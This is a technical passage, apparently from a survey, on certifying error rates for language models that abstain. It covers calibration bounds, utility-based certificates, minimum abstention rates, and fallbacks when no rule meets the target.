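The highest-coverage criterion selects the passing rule that returned the most calibration answers. The lowest-compute criterion selects the passing rule that used the fewest weighted tokens, among those with at least 60% calibration coverage. A token from the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, counts as 0.21 of a token from the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the rule that each criterion selected most often over five splits. Each split held out one fine-tuned model's answers for testing.

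| Target | Criterion | Usual choice | Coverage | Error rate | Tokens per answer | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Highest coverage | Race (5 of 5 splits) | 79.8% | 0.54% | 13,426 | 13,426 |
| 1.5% | Lowest cost | Cascade (3 of 5) | 77.7% | 0.55% | 15,558 | 4,107 |
| 2% | Highest coverage | Race (5 of 5) | 79.8% | 0.54% | 13,426 | 13,426 |
| 2% | Lowest cost | Small backward probe (5 of 5) | 63.2% | 0.61% | 3,400 | 714 |

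At the 1.5% target, the cascade has almost the same error rate as the race and uses less than a third of the weighted tokens, but its coverage is about two percentage points lower. It also generates more tokens in total, because it first asks the small model for three solutions, so the race would be cheaper for a developer who pays the same price for every token. Lee and colleagues estimate that a closely related cascade takes about 14 seconds of processor time per answer, about 30% less than the race's 20 seconds. Which rule uses fewer resources therefore depends on whether the developer counts weighted tokens, total tokens or processor time.

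The sacrifice is larger at the 2% target, where the small backward probe uses about 5% of the race's weighted tokens but answers 17 fewer questions per hundred. Running the race instead uses about 77,000 more weighted tokens for each additional question answered. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of an answer, which the 60% coverage floor does not reflect.

The researchers split the data by problem ten times, so that no problem appeared in both calibration and testing. The two criteria usually selected the same rule, which requires three fresh solutions to all agree. It answered 71.5% of questions in those splits with a 0.20% error rate, using about 16,100 tokens per answer. In most of the splits, only two of the 23 rules met the bound. The other rule requires four solutions to all agree, and it answers fewer questions and uses more tokens per answer.

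The small number of errors explains why so few rules passed. Half of the data contains about 1,160 answers. The race returns about 925 of them and can pass with at most four errors. It returned ten wrong answers over the whole dataset, an average of five per half, so it passes only when the calibration half happens to contain four or fewer, which leaves at least six in the test half. In one split all ten fell in the test half, where the error rate was 1.06%, about twice the race's rate on the whole dataset but still below the target.

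Over all 15 splits, highest-coverage selection answered 76.1% of test questions and never exceeded the 1.5% target. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the binomial test treats answers as independent. The 2,326 answers come from only 492 problems, and answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. When the researchers counted problems instead of answers, the race's upper 95% bound on the whole dataset rose from 0.91% to 1.64%, above the target even before correction for 23 rules. The bound for three unanimous solutions rose from 0.47% to 1.20%.

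Second, the researchers designed the 23 rules with knowledge of this dataset. To account for this, they also tried choosing the rules on one third of the problems, certifying them on another third and testing on the rest. At the 1.5% target, a rule passed in 10 of 20 repetitions, and coverage averaged 76.3% in those ten. A developer starting on a new task should probably expect a result closer to this one.

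### Pricing answers and abstentions

A minimum coverage of 60% is a crude way of saying that answers are valuable. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, put explicit prices on answers and abstentions. They define deployment utility as

U = E[A·v − c(1 − A)]

where A is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, v is the value of the answer, and c is the cost of abstaining. If each answer is worth 1 and each abstention costs 0.5, a system that answers 80% of questions has a utility of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per question.

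Yu and Liu require v to lie between 0 and some maximum V, and c to be at least 0. Under these assumptions, even a wrong answer is worth at least as much as an abstention. A rule that returns everything another rule returns, and more, therefore has at least as high a utility, so utility ranks such rules in the same order as coverage. Without the separate limit on the error rate, answering everything would maximize utility.

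For language models it seems more useful to let v be negative when an answer is wrong. With a value of 1 for a right answer and −w for a wrong one, a rule with coverage C and selective error rate R has utility

U = C[(1 − R) − wR] − c(1 − C)

The utility bound still applies here, because it only requires each question's utility to lie in a known range. The width of that range grows from V + c to V + max(w, c), which makes the bound wider.

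### The joint certificate

Yu and Liu use the same n calibration examples to certify the error rate, coverage and utility of m candidate rules. The developer chooses the candidates, the utility weights, the error target α and a minimum coverage π before looking at those examples.

For the error rate, they compute for each example

Z = A(L − α)

where L is the loss, equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For right-or-wrong answers this is the same loss that LEC uses, and a rule meets the target if the expected value of Z is at most zero. The procedure computes an upper bound on that expected value:

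Z̄ + √(2σ̂² ln(64m/δ) / n) + 7B ln(64m/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Z̄ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of Z in the calibration set, and B is the largest possible loss. This is an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's when the observed variance is small. The rule passes if this bound is at most zero and a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the rule's coverage is at least π.

For utility, let ū be the average over the calibration set and η the margin for sampling error, which has the same form:

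η = √(2σ̂ᵤ² ln(8m/δ) / n) + 7(c + V) ln(8m/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Among the rules that pass the error and coverage tests, the procedure selects the one with the highest certified utility, ū − η.

Yu and Liu divide the failure budget as follows:

| Statement that must hold | Share per rule | Total over m rules |
|---|---|---|
| The average of Z is within its margin | δ/(16m) | δ/16 |
| The coverage bound is valid | δ/(16m) | δ/16 |
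| The number of returned answers is not far below its expected value | δ/(16m) | at most δ/16 |
| The number of returned answers is not far above its expected value | δ/(16m) | at most δ/16 |
| The average utility is within its margin | δ/(2m) | δ/2 |
| All of these | | at most 3δ/4 |

A quarter of δ is left over. The proof that a passing rule meets the error target and the coverage minimum uses only the first two rows. The two rows on the number of returned answers are needed only to show that any rule meeting the targets by a wide enough margin will pass. A developer who doesn't need that result could drop them, and the three bounds would then use only 5δ/8. Reassigning the rest of δ would tighten the bounds only slightly, because they depend on the logarithm of their shares.

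The selected rule cannot be much worse than the best rule that passed. Suppose all the utility margins hold. Let g be the selected rule, h any other passing rule, and γᵤ the largest utility margin η among the candidates. Then:

1. The true utility of g is at least its certified utility.
2. The certified utility of g is at least that of h, because the procedure selected g.
3. The certified utility of h is its average minus η, and the average is at most η below the true utility of h. So the certified utility of h is at least its true utility minus 2η.

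Together these give U(g) ≥ U(h) − 2η ≥ U(h) − 2γᵤ. This holds for every passing h, including the best one.

Yu and Liu also compare the selected rule with the best among all candidates that meet the targets by a fixed margin, whether or not those candidates passed. The selected rule is again within 2γᵤ, but the comparison covers only candidates with at least twice the minimum coverage and an error rate at least γᵣ below the target, where

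γᵣ = 4B√(ln(64m/δ) / (nπ)) + 14B ln(64m/δ) / (3π(n − 1))

In one of the paper's main experiments, α was 0.10 and γᵣ was about 0.71. No error rate can be 0.71 below a target of 0.10, so the comparison covered no candidates and the result was vacuous.

### Results on images

All of these experiments use images, so they provide little direct evidence about certified utility for language models. On ImageNet, the candidates also varied how many labels the classifier could return for a photograph. With a 5% error target, a failure budget of 0.05, 35 candidates and 33,000 calibration images, the highest coverage certified by the joint certificate was 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three classifiers. The simplest Hoeffding bound certified nothing, because its margin exceeded the largest possible loss. A better version, which used the observed coverage in place of the minimum, matched the joint certificate's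 highest coverage for all three classifiers. However, the joint certificate passed 21 candidates instead of 7 for the weakest classifier, and 33 instead of 27 for the other two.

The joint certificate did best on COCO, a collection of photographs in which the model labels every pixel. The loss was the share of mislabeled pixels, the target was 10%, and each of 30 random splits had 4,000 calibration images. The joint certificate found a passing rule in 29 splits, with a median coverage of 22.1%, whereas the Hoeffding bound found none in any split. The median certified utility was 0.199, and the selected rule was within 0.062 of the best passing rule.

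On ADE20K, another pixel-labelling dataset, the Hoeffding bound did better by 4.3 percentage points with one model and 10.7 with another. The calibration set had only 1,500 images, and the loss was 1 or 0 depending on whether the labelling met a quality threshold. Binary losses vary more than the share of wrong pixels does, which widens the empirical Bernstein bound. Right-or-wrong labels for language-model answers resemble the ADE20K losses more than the COCO ones.

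Even on ImageNet, the joint certificate's error bound had a margin 1.5 to 1.6 times as large as that of a Bernstein bound computed only on the accepted images. Yu and Liu point out that the Bernstein bound certifies neither coverage nor utility. But a developer can combine separate bounds by dividing δ among them, so for right-or-wrong answers it makes sense to use the Clopper–Pearson bound for errors and keep Yu and Liu's bound for utility.

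### How the price of a wrong answer changes the choice

Suppose there are 2,000 calibration questions, a 10% error target and δ = 0.05. Two rules were fixed in advance:

| Rule | Returned | Right | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,600 | 1,488 | 112 | 7% | 8.6% |
| Strict | 1,200 | 1,188 | 12 | 1% | 1.9% |

Half of δ goes to the two error bounds and half to the utility bounds. Both rules pass. The loose rule would have failed the joint certificate's own error test, because its bound on the average of Z is −0.024 + 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.005, just above zero. The developer would then have had to use the strict rule and lose 20 percentage points of coverage.

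Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one −w and an abstention 0. The table gives the average utility per question, with the certified utility in brackets.

| Price of a wrong answer (w) | Loose rule | Strict rule | Highest certified utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 (0.631) | 0.588 (0.536) | Loose |
| 3 | 0.576 (0.476) | 0.576 (0.506) | Strict |
| 10 | 0.184 (−0.081) | 0.534 (0.388) | Strict |

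Choosing the rule with the highest coverage would select the loose rule whatever the penalty w for a wrong answer. The loose rule returns 400 more answers than the strict rule, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong. If one wrong answer cancels out three right ones (w = 3), these additional answers add no net utility, so the two rules have equal average utility. A quarter of the additional answers are wrong, even though the loose rule's overall error rate is only 7%.

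The certified utilities cross earlier, at an error penalty of about 2.5. Larger penalties make the loose rule's utility vary more from question to question, so its margin is larger. At w = 10 its average utility is positive but its certified utility is negative, so we can't conclude from the data that the loose rule is better than abstaining on every question.

At that setting γᵤ is 0.265, so the general result guarantees only that the strict rule's utility is within 0.53 of the best. The same bounds also show that the loose rule's true utility is at most 0.184 + 0.265 = 0.449 and the strict rule's is at least 0.388, so choosing the strict rule loses at most about 0.06. This comparison uses no more of the failure budget, since the utility bounds already cover both directions.

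Penalizing abstentions, by contrast, favors the rule that answers more questions. If the penalty for each abstention equals the value of a right answer, perhaps because a person then has to answer the question, the 400 additional answers also avoid 400 units of penalty. The two rules then have equal average utility when the penalty for a wrong answer is 7 instead of 3.

The mathematics answers allow a similar calculation with real counts. On the whole dataset, the race returned 1,857 answers with 10 wrong, requiring three unanimous solutions returned 1,665 with 3 wrong, and requiring four returned about 1,619 with none wrong. Ignoring compute, the race has the highest average utility if a wrong answer outweighs fewer than about 23 right ones, and requiring four unanimous solutions has the highest if it outweighs more. Requiring three is never the best of these rules, but if the race fails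 certification, it is better than requiring four as long as a wrong answer outweighs fewer than about 14 right ones. These thresholds are rough because the data contain only ten errors, but they are high enough that many developers would know which side their application falls on.

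## How much a system must abstain to reach an error target

The language model's overall error rate, μ, is the share of its answers that are wrong when the system never abstains. This rate limits how many questions the system can answer under any abstention rule that meets the error target α. If μ is at or below α, the system can answer every question. Otherwise, it has to withhold some answers, and the share of correct answers determines the minimum it must withhold.

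### The minimum abstention rate

Let C be the coverage of a rule and R its selective error rate. The right answers it returns make up a share C(1 − R) of all questions, which can't exceed 1 − μ, the share the model gets right. A rule that meets the target has R ≤ α, so

C(1 − α) ≤ C(1 − R) ≤ 1 − μ

C ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α)

abstention = 1 − C ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The second line is an upper limit on coverage, and the third restates it as a minimum abstention rate. Kotte gives two examples with a 10% error target, both from a task in which models pick out names in news articles. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, μ was 0.24, so any valid rule must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. With the 3-billion-parameter version, μ was 0.42, so the minimum is 35.6%.

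A system abstains least when it ranks answers perfectly, scoring every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 76 right, and must keep its error rate to 10%. With a perfect ranking, the system can return all 76 right answers and about 8.4 wrong ones, which make up 10% of the 84.4 returned. It withholds the other 15.6, all of them wrong. Withholding only 14 wrong answers would miss the target, because the 10 remaining errors would be among 86 returned answers, an error rate of 11.6%.

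This example treats each answer as right or wrong, but in the name-finding task an answer can be partly right, and Kotte gives it a loss between 0 and 1. The formula's minimum still holds, but even a perfect ranking may not reach it. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the minimum is one third, yet the best rule abstains on half of the inputs. If every answer has a loss of 0.24, withholding some of them doesn't change the average.

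The developer also has to estimate μ. With 1,000 labelled answers, Kotte's correction for sampling error lowers the minimum abstention rate by 4.3 percentage points. A developer who observes an error rate of 24% can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the system must abstain on at least 11.3% of questions.

### When the score carries no information

The minimum describes the best case. In the worst case, the score is independent of whether the answer is right, so the answers above any threshold have the same error rate, μ, as the full set. If μ is 24% and the system withholds half of its answers, 24% of the rest are still wrong. Raising the threshold doesn't lower this rate, so the system can meet a 10% target only by withholding every answer.

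If a developer knows only that μ is 0.24, the necessary abstention rate could be anywhere from 15.6% to 100%. Kotte proves both bounds. The score determines where in that range the system falls.

If the score is uninformative, the system must abstain on everything when the target is below μ and may answer everything when the target is at or above μ.

### Three causes of further abstention

Real systems abstain more than the minimum mainly because the score ranks some wrong answers above right ones, the calibration set is small, or the error bound is looser than it needs to be.

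A hypothetical model has an error rate of μ = 0.24 when it answers every question. The target error rate is 10%, and δ = 0.05. If the system returns only the most confident share C of its answers, their error rate is 0.24 × C², so the most confident half has an error rate of 6%. In this example, the developer tests thresholds in a fixed order, and errors in the calibration set occur in exactly these proportions. Each row of the table removes one cause.

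| Ranking | Calibration answers | Bound | Coverage | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 1,000 | Hoeffding | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Imperfect | 1,000 | Clopper–Pearson | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Imperfect | unlimited | none needed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Perfect | unlimited | none needed | 84.4% | 15.6% |

The abstention rate in the first row is 59.7%. The loose bound accounts for 17.0 percentage points of this, the limited number of labels for 7.2, and the imperfect ranking for 19.9. The remaining 15.6 points are the minimum for this model.

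Collecting ten times as many labels would raise coverage in the second row to about 62%. A better score, with a selective error rate of 0.24 × C³, would raise coverage to about 70% with the original 1,000 labels, which is more than the original score could achieve with unlimited labels. A better model, with μ = 0.15 and a selective error rate of 0.15 × C², would raise coverage to about 74%.

Answers near the threshold are much less reliable than the average returned answer. In the third row, an answer right at the threshold has a 30% chance of being wrong. The system should still return it, because more reliable answers bring the average error rate down to 10%. A rule that limited every answer to a 10% chance of error would return only 37% of answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the largest coverage at a given target comes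 from a threshold on the true error probability, and that this threshold is never below the target. If many answers tie at the threshold, the best rule may return a random portion of them.

### How much of the ranking gap a developer can close

In the PriceCheck experiments on competition mathematics, coverage depended strongly on the score. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same answers and the same binomial test. With an overall error rate of 4.3%, the maximum possible coverage at the 1.5% target is 97.2%, and PriceCheck's rules averaged 76.1%. Coverage was 69.5% with a language model prompted to judge the answers and 10.2% with one of the trained reward models (which score solutions), counting splits with no certificate as zero. When the score was the generating model's own confidence, no rule passed the test on any split at any target, although that score ranked answers better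 than chance.

PriceCheck abstained on almost 24% of the answers, although the model's errors required it to withhold less than 3%. Ranking is one reason for the difference. The margin for sampling error also seems to have mattered, because the rule PriceCheck usually selected had an error rate of 0.54%, well below the target.

A perfect ranking is usually impossible because it would require knowing which answers are right. If the available information gives each of 100 answers a 50% chance of being right, no score based on that information can put the right ones first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes the gap from a perfect ranking to five causes: noise in the labels, limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. This list is more useful than the paper's formula,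 whose terms can add up to less than the actual gap. In the two-class version, the term for model limits is zero for a classifier that always predicts the second class, however often it is wrong.

Recalibrating a score with a formula that preserves the order of the answers does not change the coverage at a given error rate. Temperature scaling is a standard recalibration method that can slightly alter the order. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. For a language model, this is a reason to look for a score that uses new information, such as agreement among repeated answers, before rescaling the old one.

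Confident mistakes can make an error target unreachable at any threshold, even with a recent model. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna on MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests in many languages, and on XNLI, which asks in 15 languages whether one sentence follows from another. The model could answer 80% of the English MASSIVE requests with an observed error rate of 5%. On XNLI, no threshold brought the observed error rate down to 5% in any language. At 50% coverage, it was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu. These rates include no margin for sampling error, so more labels would not have brought them down to 5%. Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of the errors.

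### The 2026 study of structured generation

Kotte's study tests how often systems can meet a target when the output must fit a fixed format. The four tasks are finding names in text, answering short factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions, and extracting data into JSON, a structured text format. The six models are Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 billion, and Ministral with 8 billion. Larger models had lower minimums at the 10% target, as the table shows for the smallest and largest Qwen models.

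| Dataset | μ, 3B | Minimum abstention, 3B | μ, 72B | Minimum abstention, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news articles) | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| NQ Open (questions typed into Google) | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| MMLU science (multiple choice) | 53% | 47.8% | 28% | 20.0% |
| MMLU humanities (multiple choice) | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |
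| JSON extraction | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study tried 179 combinations of model, dataset and score at each target, with δ = 0.1. It compared the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds with a betting test, which builds up evidence against a high error rate one answer at a time. The betting test certified the most combinations at strict targets:

| Target | JSON extraction (22 combinations) | Other tasks (157 combinations) |
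|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 0 |
| 10% | 19 | 0 |
| 15% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 21 | 4 |

At a 40% error target, the best of the three bounds certified 28% of combinations for finding names, 13% for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice.

Kotte presents the failures at strict targets as predicted by the minimum abstention rate. That minimum explains why these systems must abstain, but not why they failed to get a certificate. For the 72B model on MMLU humanities, it rules out only coverage above 92.2%. Most of the failures must come from the scores, the number of labels or the testing procedure.

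The scores for the largest model were particularly weak. Kotte didn't sample repeated answers from the 72B model, which left only two scores, both based on token probabilities. On CoNLL-2003, these scores had an average AUROC of about 0.54 across models, close to the 0.5 of an uninformative score. The 72B results on that dataset look much like the all-or-nothing case. With μ at 24%, the system got a certificate at a 25% target and answered everything at 30%.

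The testing procedure may have caused other failures. As with the merged scores, a good score can fail at the strict first threshold because that threshold may accept as few as 20 answers. At a 10% target, even the betting test needs 49 accepted answers with no errors to pass.

### Observed abstention against the minimum

In none of the 35 certified cases with μ above the target did abstention fall below the minimum. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it is weak evidence that the minimum predicts abstention, because no valid rule can go below it. The size of the excess is more informative. For TriviaQA at a 20% target, Kotte's original run gives these rates for the best score:

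| Model | μ | Minimum abstention | Observed abstention | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34% | 17.5% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 31.3% | 49% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 43.8% | 64% | 18% |

The models rank in the same order in both abstention columns, and the excess is about 10 to 20 points. However, the original run apparently searched thresholds without stopping at the first failure, so these rows are measurements without a certified guarantee.

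At stricter error targets, the minimum and actual abstention rates no longer agree. For the 14B model on TriviaQA, a 10% target required abstaining on at least 26.7% of questions, but the system abstained on 99%. At a 15% target, it abstained on 35%.

Kotte also reports an average abstention rate of 7.5% for certified systems at the 10% target, compared with about 85% for uncertified thresholds. This comparison is misleading because the first average covers only the combinations that got a certificate, most or all of which were JSON extraction, while the second covers all tasks.

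Combining scores can reduce only the part of abstention caused by ranking. Here it barely improved AUROC and produced no new certificates. On the same data splits, the combined scores produced 2 certificates with the betting test, compared with 13 for the best individual scores. In those two cases, combining scores reduced abstention by about 1.9 percentage points.

The amount of labelled calibration data and the choice of bound had clearer effects. When Kotte raised the share of data used for calibration from 10% to 70%, the share of combinations certified rose from 1.1% to 7.5% with the Hoeffding bound and from 4.2% to 11.9% with the betting test. With only 25% of the data, the betting test certified 8.0%, more than the Hoeffding bound did with 70%. The betting test's gains then levelled off, and its certified share rose by only half a percentage point between 55% and 70%.

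### What to infer from a high abstention rate

A user who knows only the target and the abstention rate can put an upper limit on the model's overall error rate. Wrong answers make up at most a share α of the returned answers, and at worst all the withheld ones are wrong too. So if the certificate is true,

μ ≤ α + (1 − α) × abstention rate

If a system meets a 10% error target while abstaining on 5% of questions, the model is wrong on at most 14.5% of all questions. With 59.7% abstention, as in the first row of the invented example, the maximum is 64%, although that model was wrong on only 24%. A low abstention rate is therefore evidence of a good model, but a high one doesn't show that the model is bad.

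The developer can estimate two abstention rates from the calibration labels. The overall error count gives the minimum rate. The largest coverage at which the observed selective error rate is at most α, with no margin added, gives roughly the rate the current score could achieve with unlimited labels. This second estimate is slightly optimistic, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a certificate. In the invented example, the two rates are 15.6% and 35.5%, and the certified rule with the Clopper–Pearson bound abstains 42.7% of the time.

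More labels can close only the gap between the last two figures, so they help little when that gap is small. A tighter bound acts on the same gap and takes almost no extra effort, so it makes sense to try it first. A better score can reduce abstention towards 15.6%, though nobody knows in advance how close it can get. Going below 15.6% at the same target requires a model that makes fewer mistakes. In Kotte's study, the average error rate fell from 49% to 43% to 36% as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 7 to 14 billion parameters, which lowers the minimum abstention rate at a 10% target from 43% to 29%.

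## What the system does when no rule meets the bound

Calibration can end without any certified error bound at or below α, for example because the model is wrong too often or the developer has too few labels. The developer then needs a fallback, which decides what happens to incoming questions. The common fallbacks leave very different guarantees:

| Fallback | What users receive | What still holds |
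|---|---|---|
| Deploy the rule with the smallest bound | Answers that clear its threshold | With probability 1 − δ, the error rate is at most Û, but Û is above α |
| Refuse to deploy | Whatever they used before | Nothing about the old system |
| Abstain on everything | "I don't know" | No answer is wrong, because there are no answers |
| Raise α | Answers from a rule that meets the new target | The error rate is at most the new α, if the bounds permit a late change |
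| Escalate | Answers from a search tool, a larger model or a person | Only what a certificate for the combined system covers |

The results below are an invented example. The developer has 1,000 labelled answers, a target error rate of 10%, and a failure budget of 0.05 split equally among three rules with fixed thresholds.

| Rule | Returned | Wrong | Observed error rate | Û |
|---|---|---|---|---|
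| Token probability | 400 | 120 | 30% | 35.2% |
| Self-consistency | 300 | 66 | 22% | 27.6% |
| Both scores | 200 | 36 | 18% | 24.6% |

None of the three passes.

### SGen returns the failed rule with the smallest bound

When all of its searches fail, SGen-Semi returns the failed rule with the smallest Û. Here that is the rule with both scores. Lee and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "controllable" as opposed to "correct". With R for the true selective error rate of the returned rule, the two guarantees are

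correct: P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

controllable: P(R ≤ Û) ≥ 1 − δ

A controllable procedure gives a valid upper limit on the error rate, but that limit may be above the target. In the example, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 24.6%. The same counts make it almost certain that the rule misses the 10% target, since a rule with a 10% error rate would make at least 36 errors in 200 answers less than once in a thousand samples.

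Lee and colleagues adopt the weaker notion because a correct procedure often doesn't exist for a given α and δ. One does exist if it may also return a rule under which the model never answers. Methods that return sets of possible answers can similarly fall back on the set of all answers, which certainly contains the right one. SGen-Semi can't return a rule under which the model never answers, so it always returns one under which the model answers some questions.

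Each of SGen's three searches returns a flag showing whether it succeeded, but the final step drops this flag and returns only the thresholds, Û and the names of the scores. The operator therefore has to compare Û with α to check whether the rule meets the target. An operator who copies only the thresholds into the deployed system may wrongly assume that they meet the 10% target. Out of 10,000 questions, the system would answer about 2,000, and the operator would expect at most 200 wrong answers. At the observed error rate, about 360 would be wrong, and the bound allows up to 492. The operator can't detect the problem from coverage, because a rule that met the target could also answer 20% of questions.

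A rule that fails to meet the bound can still be good. For example, the token-probability rule for GPT-3.5-Turbo failed even though its test error was far below the target. An operator can't tell from the thresholds alone whether a failed rule is good or bad.

Û is the smallest bound among the thresholds the search visited, though Lee and colleagues describe it as the minimum achievable level. In a failed search on one score, every step moves to a stricter threshold, so the search visits thresholds that return about a half, a quarter, an eighth of the calibration answers, and so on. A threshold that returns 35% might have a smaller bound, but the search never tests it.

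When every test fails, the binary search visits the same thresholds whatever the details of the labels. The earlier doubt, that the labels determine which thresholds it visits, therefore doesn't apply here, and dividing the budget by the number of steps is enough. So the fallback's Û doesn't depend on a well-ordered score, although the proof for passing rules does.

The printed algorithm for SGen-Sup, the fully supervised version, instead returns the last threshold it visited, whether or not that threshold passed. With about 3,700 calibration answers, if every threshold fails, the search ends after 12 steps at a threshold that only the highest-scoring answer meets. At δ = 0.02, the bound there is at least 99.8%, which makes it useless. This system would abstain on almost everything, so it is less dangerous than SGen-Semi's fallback.

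### Returning no rule

Yu and Liu's joint certificate returns INFEASIBLE when no candidate rule passes both the error test and the coverage test, so the operator has no threshold to deploy by mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure returns either INFEASIBLE or a rule that meets the error and coverage targets.

The system can return INFEASIBLE even when the target is within reach. In the COCO experiment, no rule passed in one of 30 random splits, although the model and the candidates were the same in every split. INFEASIBLE alone also doesn't show how close the best rule came to passing. A developer whose best bound is 10.4% probably needs a few more labels, while one whose best bound is 24.6% probably needs a better score or model. It seems best for the system to return an explicit failure with all the bounds and no deployable threshold.

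Refusing to deploy can leave users with more errors. If they already have the same model without abstention, and it is wrong on 45% of questions, the failed rule with both scores would probably reduce their error rate to about 18%. Whether to use that rule depends on the alternatives, and a developer who does use it can be honest about it by reporting the 24.6% bound.

If the system abstains on every question, it gives no wrong answers. Its selective error rate is undefined because the number of returned answers is zero. The formal guarantee holds, but someone still has to deal with every question.

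After a failed certification, the developer may also collect a new calibration set and try again, but each attempt adds another chance of a false certificate, even with fresh data. If a rule's error rate is just above the target and each attempt has a 5% chance of falsely certifying it, 14 independent attempts have a 51% chance of producing at least one false certificate. The developer can plan for retries by allotting half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, and an eighth to the third, halving the share each time. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the first three attempts then need 36, 42 and 49 accepted answers if none is wrong, compared with 29 for a single attempt that uses all of δ.

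### Raising the target after seeing the results

In the example, the developer can raise the target to 25% after seeing the table and deploy the rule with both scores. With a 30% target, self-consistency also passes, and coverage rises from 20% to 30%. Neither change weakens the guarantee, because the three bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95% and don't depend on the target α, which the developer uses only for the final comparison.

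For the same reason, a developer with one fixed rule can compute its Clopper–Pearson bound first and then choose any error target α at or above it. The developer can do the same with a fixed grid of rules by using a union bound.

Fixed-order testing does not keep its guarantee when a developer tries several targets in turn. It can use the full allowed failure probability, δ, at every threshold because only the first threshold that misses the target can cause a false certificate, and which threshold that is depends on the target. Suppose δ is 5%, a strict threshold has a true error rate of 12%, and a looser one has 17%. At a 10% target, a false certificate requires the strict threshold to pass. At a 15% target, the strict threshold meets the target, so a false certificate requires the looser one to pass. These are different events, and each may have a probability of up to 5%. A developer who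 tries targets of 10%, 15% and 20% until one passes could therefore have a false-certificate probability of up to 15%. Listing the three targets in advance and giving each a third of δ would keep the total to at most 5%.

SGen falls in between, because the proof by Lee and colleagues bounds the error rates of all the rules that the searches visit, but no others. A developer may raise α to any of those bounds, although the code would have to keep them all, since it returns only one. But a search with a higher target would have tested some different rules. Suppose the threshold that returns half of the answers has a bound of 36% and the one that returns a quarter has a bound of 28%. With a new target of 30%, the second threshold passes, and a new search would next test one that returns about three eighths. The original search has no bound for that threshold, so testing it requires more of the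 failure budget.

Yu and Liu's certificate bounds the average of a loss that includes the target, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a later change to the target.

A valid certificate for a 25% error rate doesn't make that rate acceptable. If the developer chose a 10% limit because wrong answers are harmful, they are just as harmful when no rule meets that limit.

### Abstaining after a failure does not control the average

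A system that abstains whenever certification fails can still miss its target on average, as the following example shows.

Suppose the target error rate is α = 0.2 and a model's answers are wrong 40% of the time. The only rule available returns every answer. The developer labels 14 answers and passes the rule only if all 14 are right. This test is valid at δ = 0.05 because a rule with a 20% error rate would pass with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The rule here has a 40% error rate, so it passes with probability 0.6¹⁴, or 0.078%.

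If 100,000 teams run this procedure, about 78 of them pass and deploy the model, and all the others abstain. Every answer that any user receives comes from those 78 teams, and 40% of these answers are wrong:

expected selective error = (0.00078 × 0.4) / 0.00078 = 0.4

The teams that abstain add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so they can't bring the ratio down.

In this example, the expected selective error exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 20%. The guarantee on error certificates still holds, because far fewer than 5% of teams have a false certificate. FDR over a batch and the rate of wrong answers among all questions are both well below the target, at about 0.03%, because they count an abstaining team as having no errors.

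The problem arises for SC-LEC, whose guarantee on expected selective error holds with probability 1 − δ over the data that certify its anchor. Wang, Ye and colleagues show that averaging over those data as well gives only

expected selective error ≤ α + (1 − α)δ / coverage

where coverage is also an average and includes the runs that abstain. They point out that abstaining after a failed certification doesn't remove the extra term. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 28% when average coverage is 50%, and 60% when it is 10%. At 4% or 5% coverage it is no limit at all. To keep the limit at 22% with 10% coverage, the developer would have to reduce δ to 0.0025.

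The average matters most to a company that runs the procedure for many customers. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, and no available rule meets the target for 900 of them. With δ = 0.05, up to 45 of those 900 could receive false certificates on average. If 60 of the other 100 customers receive true ones, up to 45 of the 105 certificates could be false on average, even though the procedure met its guarantee.

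### Escalating to a web search

A system can also respond to a low score by trying to get a better answer. The certificate then has to cover the new answers as well as the original ones.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, do this for a language model that judges whether another model's answers are correct. The judge's verdict plays the role of the answer here, and it is wrong if it disagrees with the label. The system works in up to three steps:

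1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, the system returns the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks for a new verdict. If the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, the system returns that one.
3. Otherwise it abstains and flags the case for a person.

During calibration, the developer runs both kinds of judgement on every labelled example. Each example then has one definite outcome for a fixed pair of thresholds, so the number of wrong verdicts among those returned is binomial, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the verdicts from both steps together.

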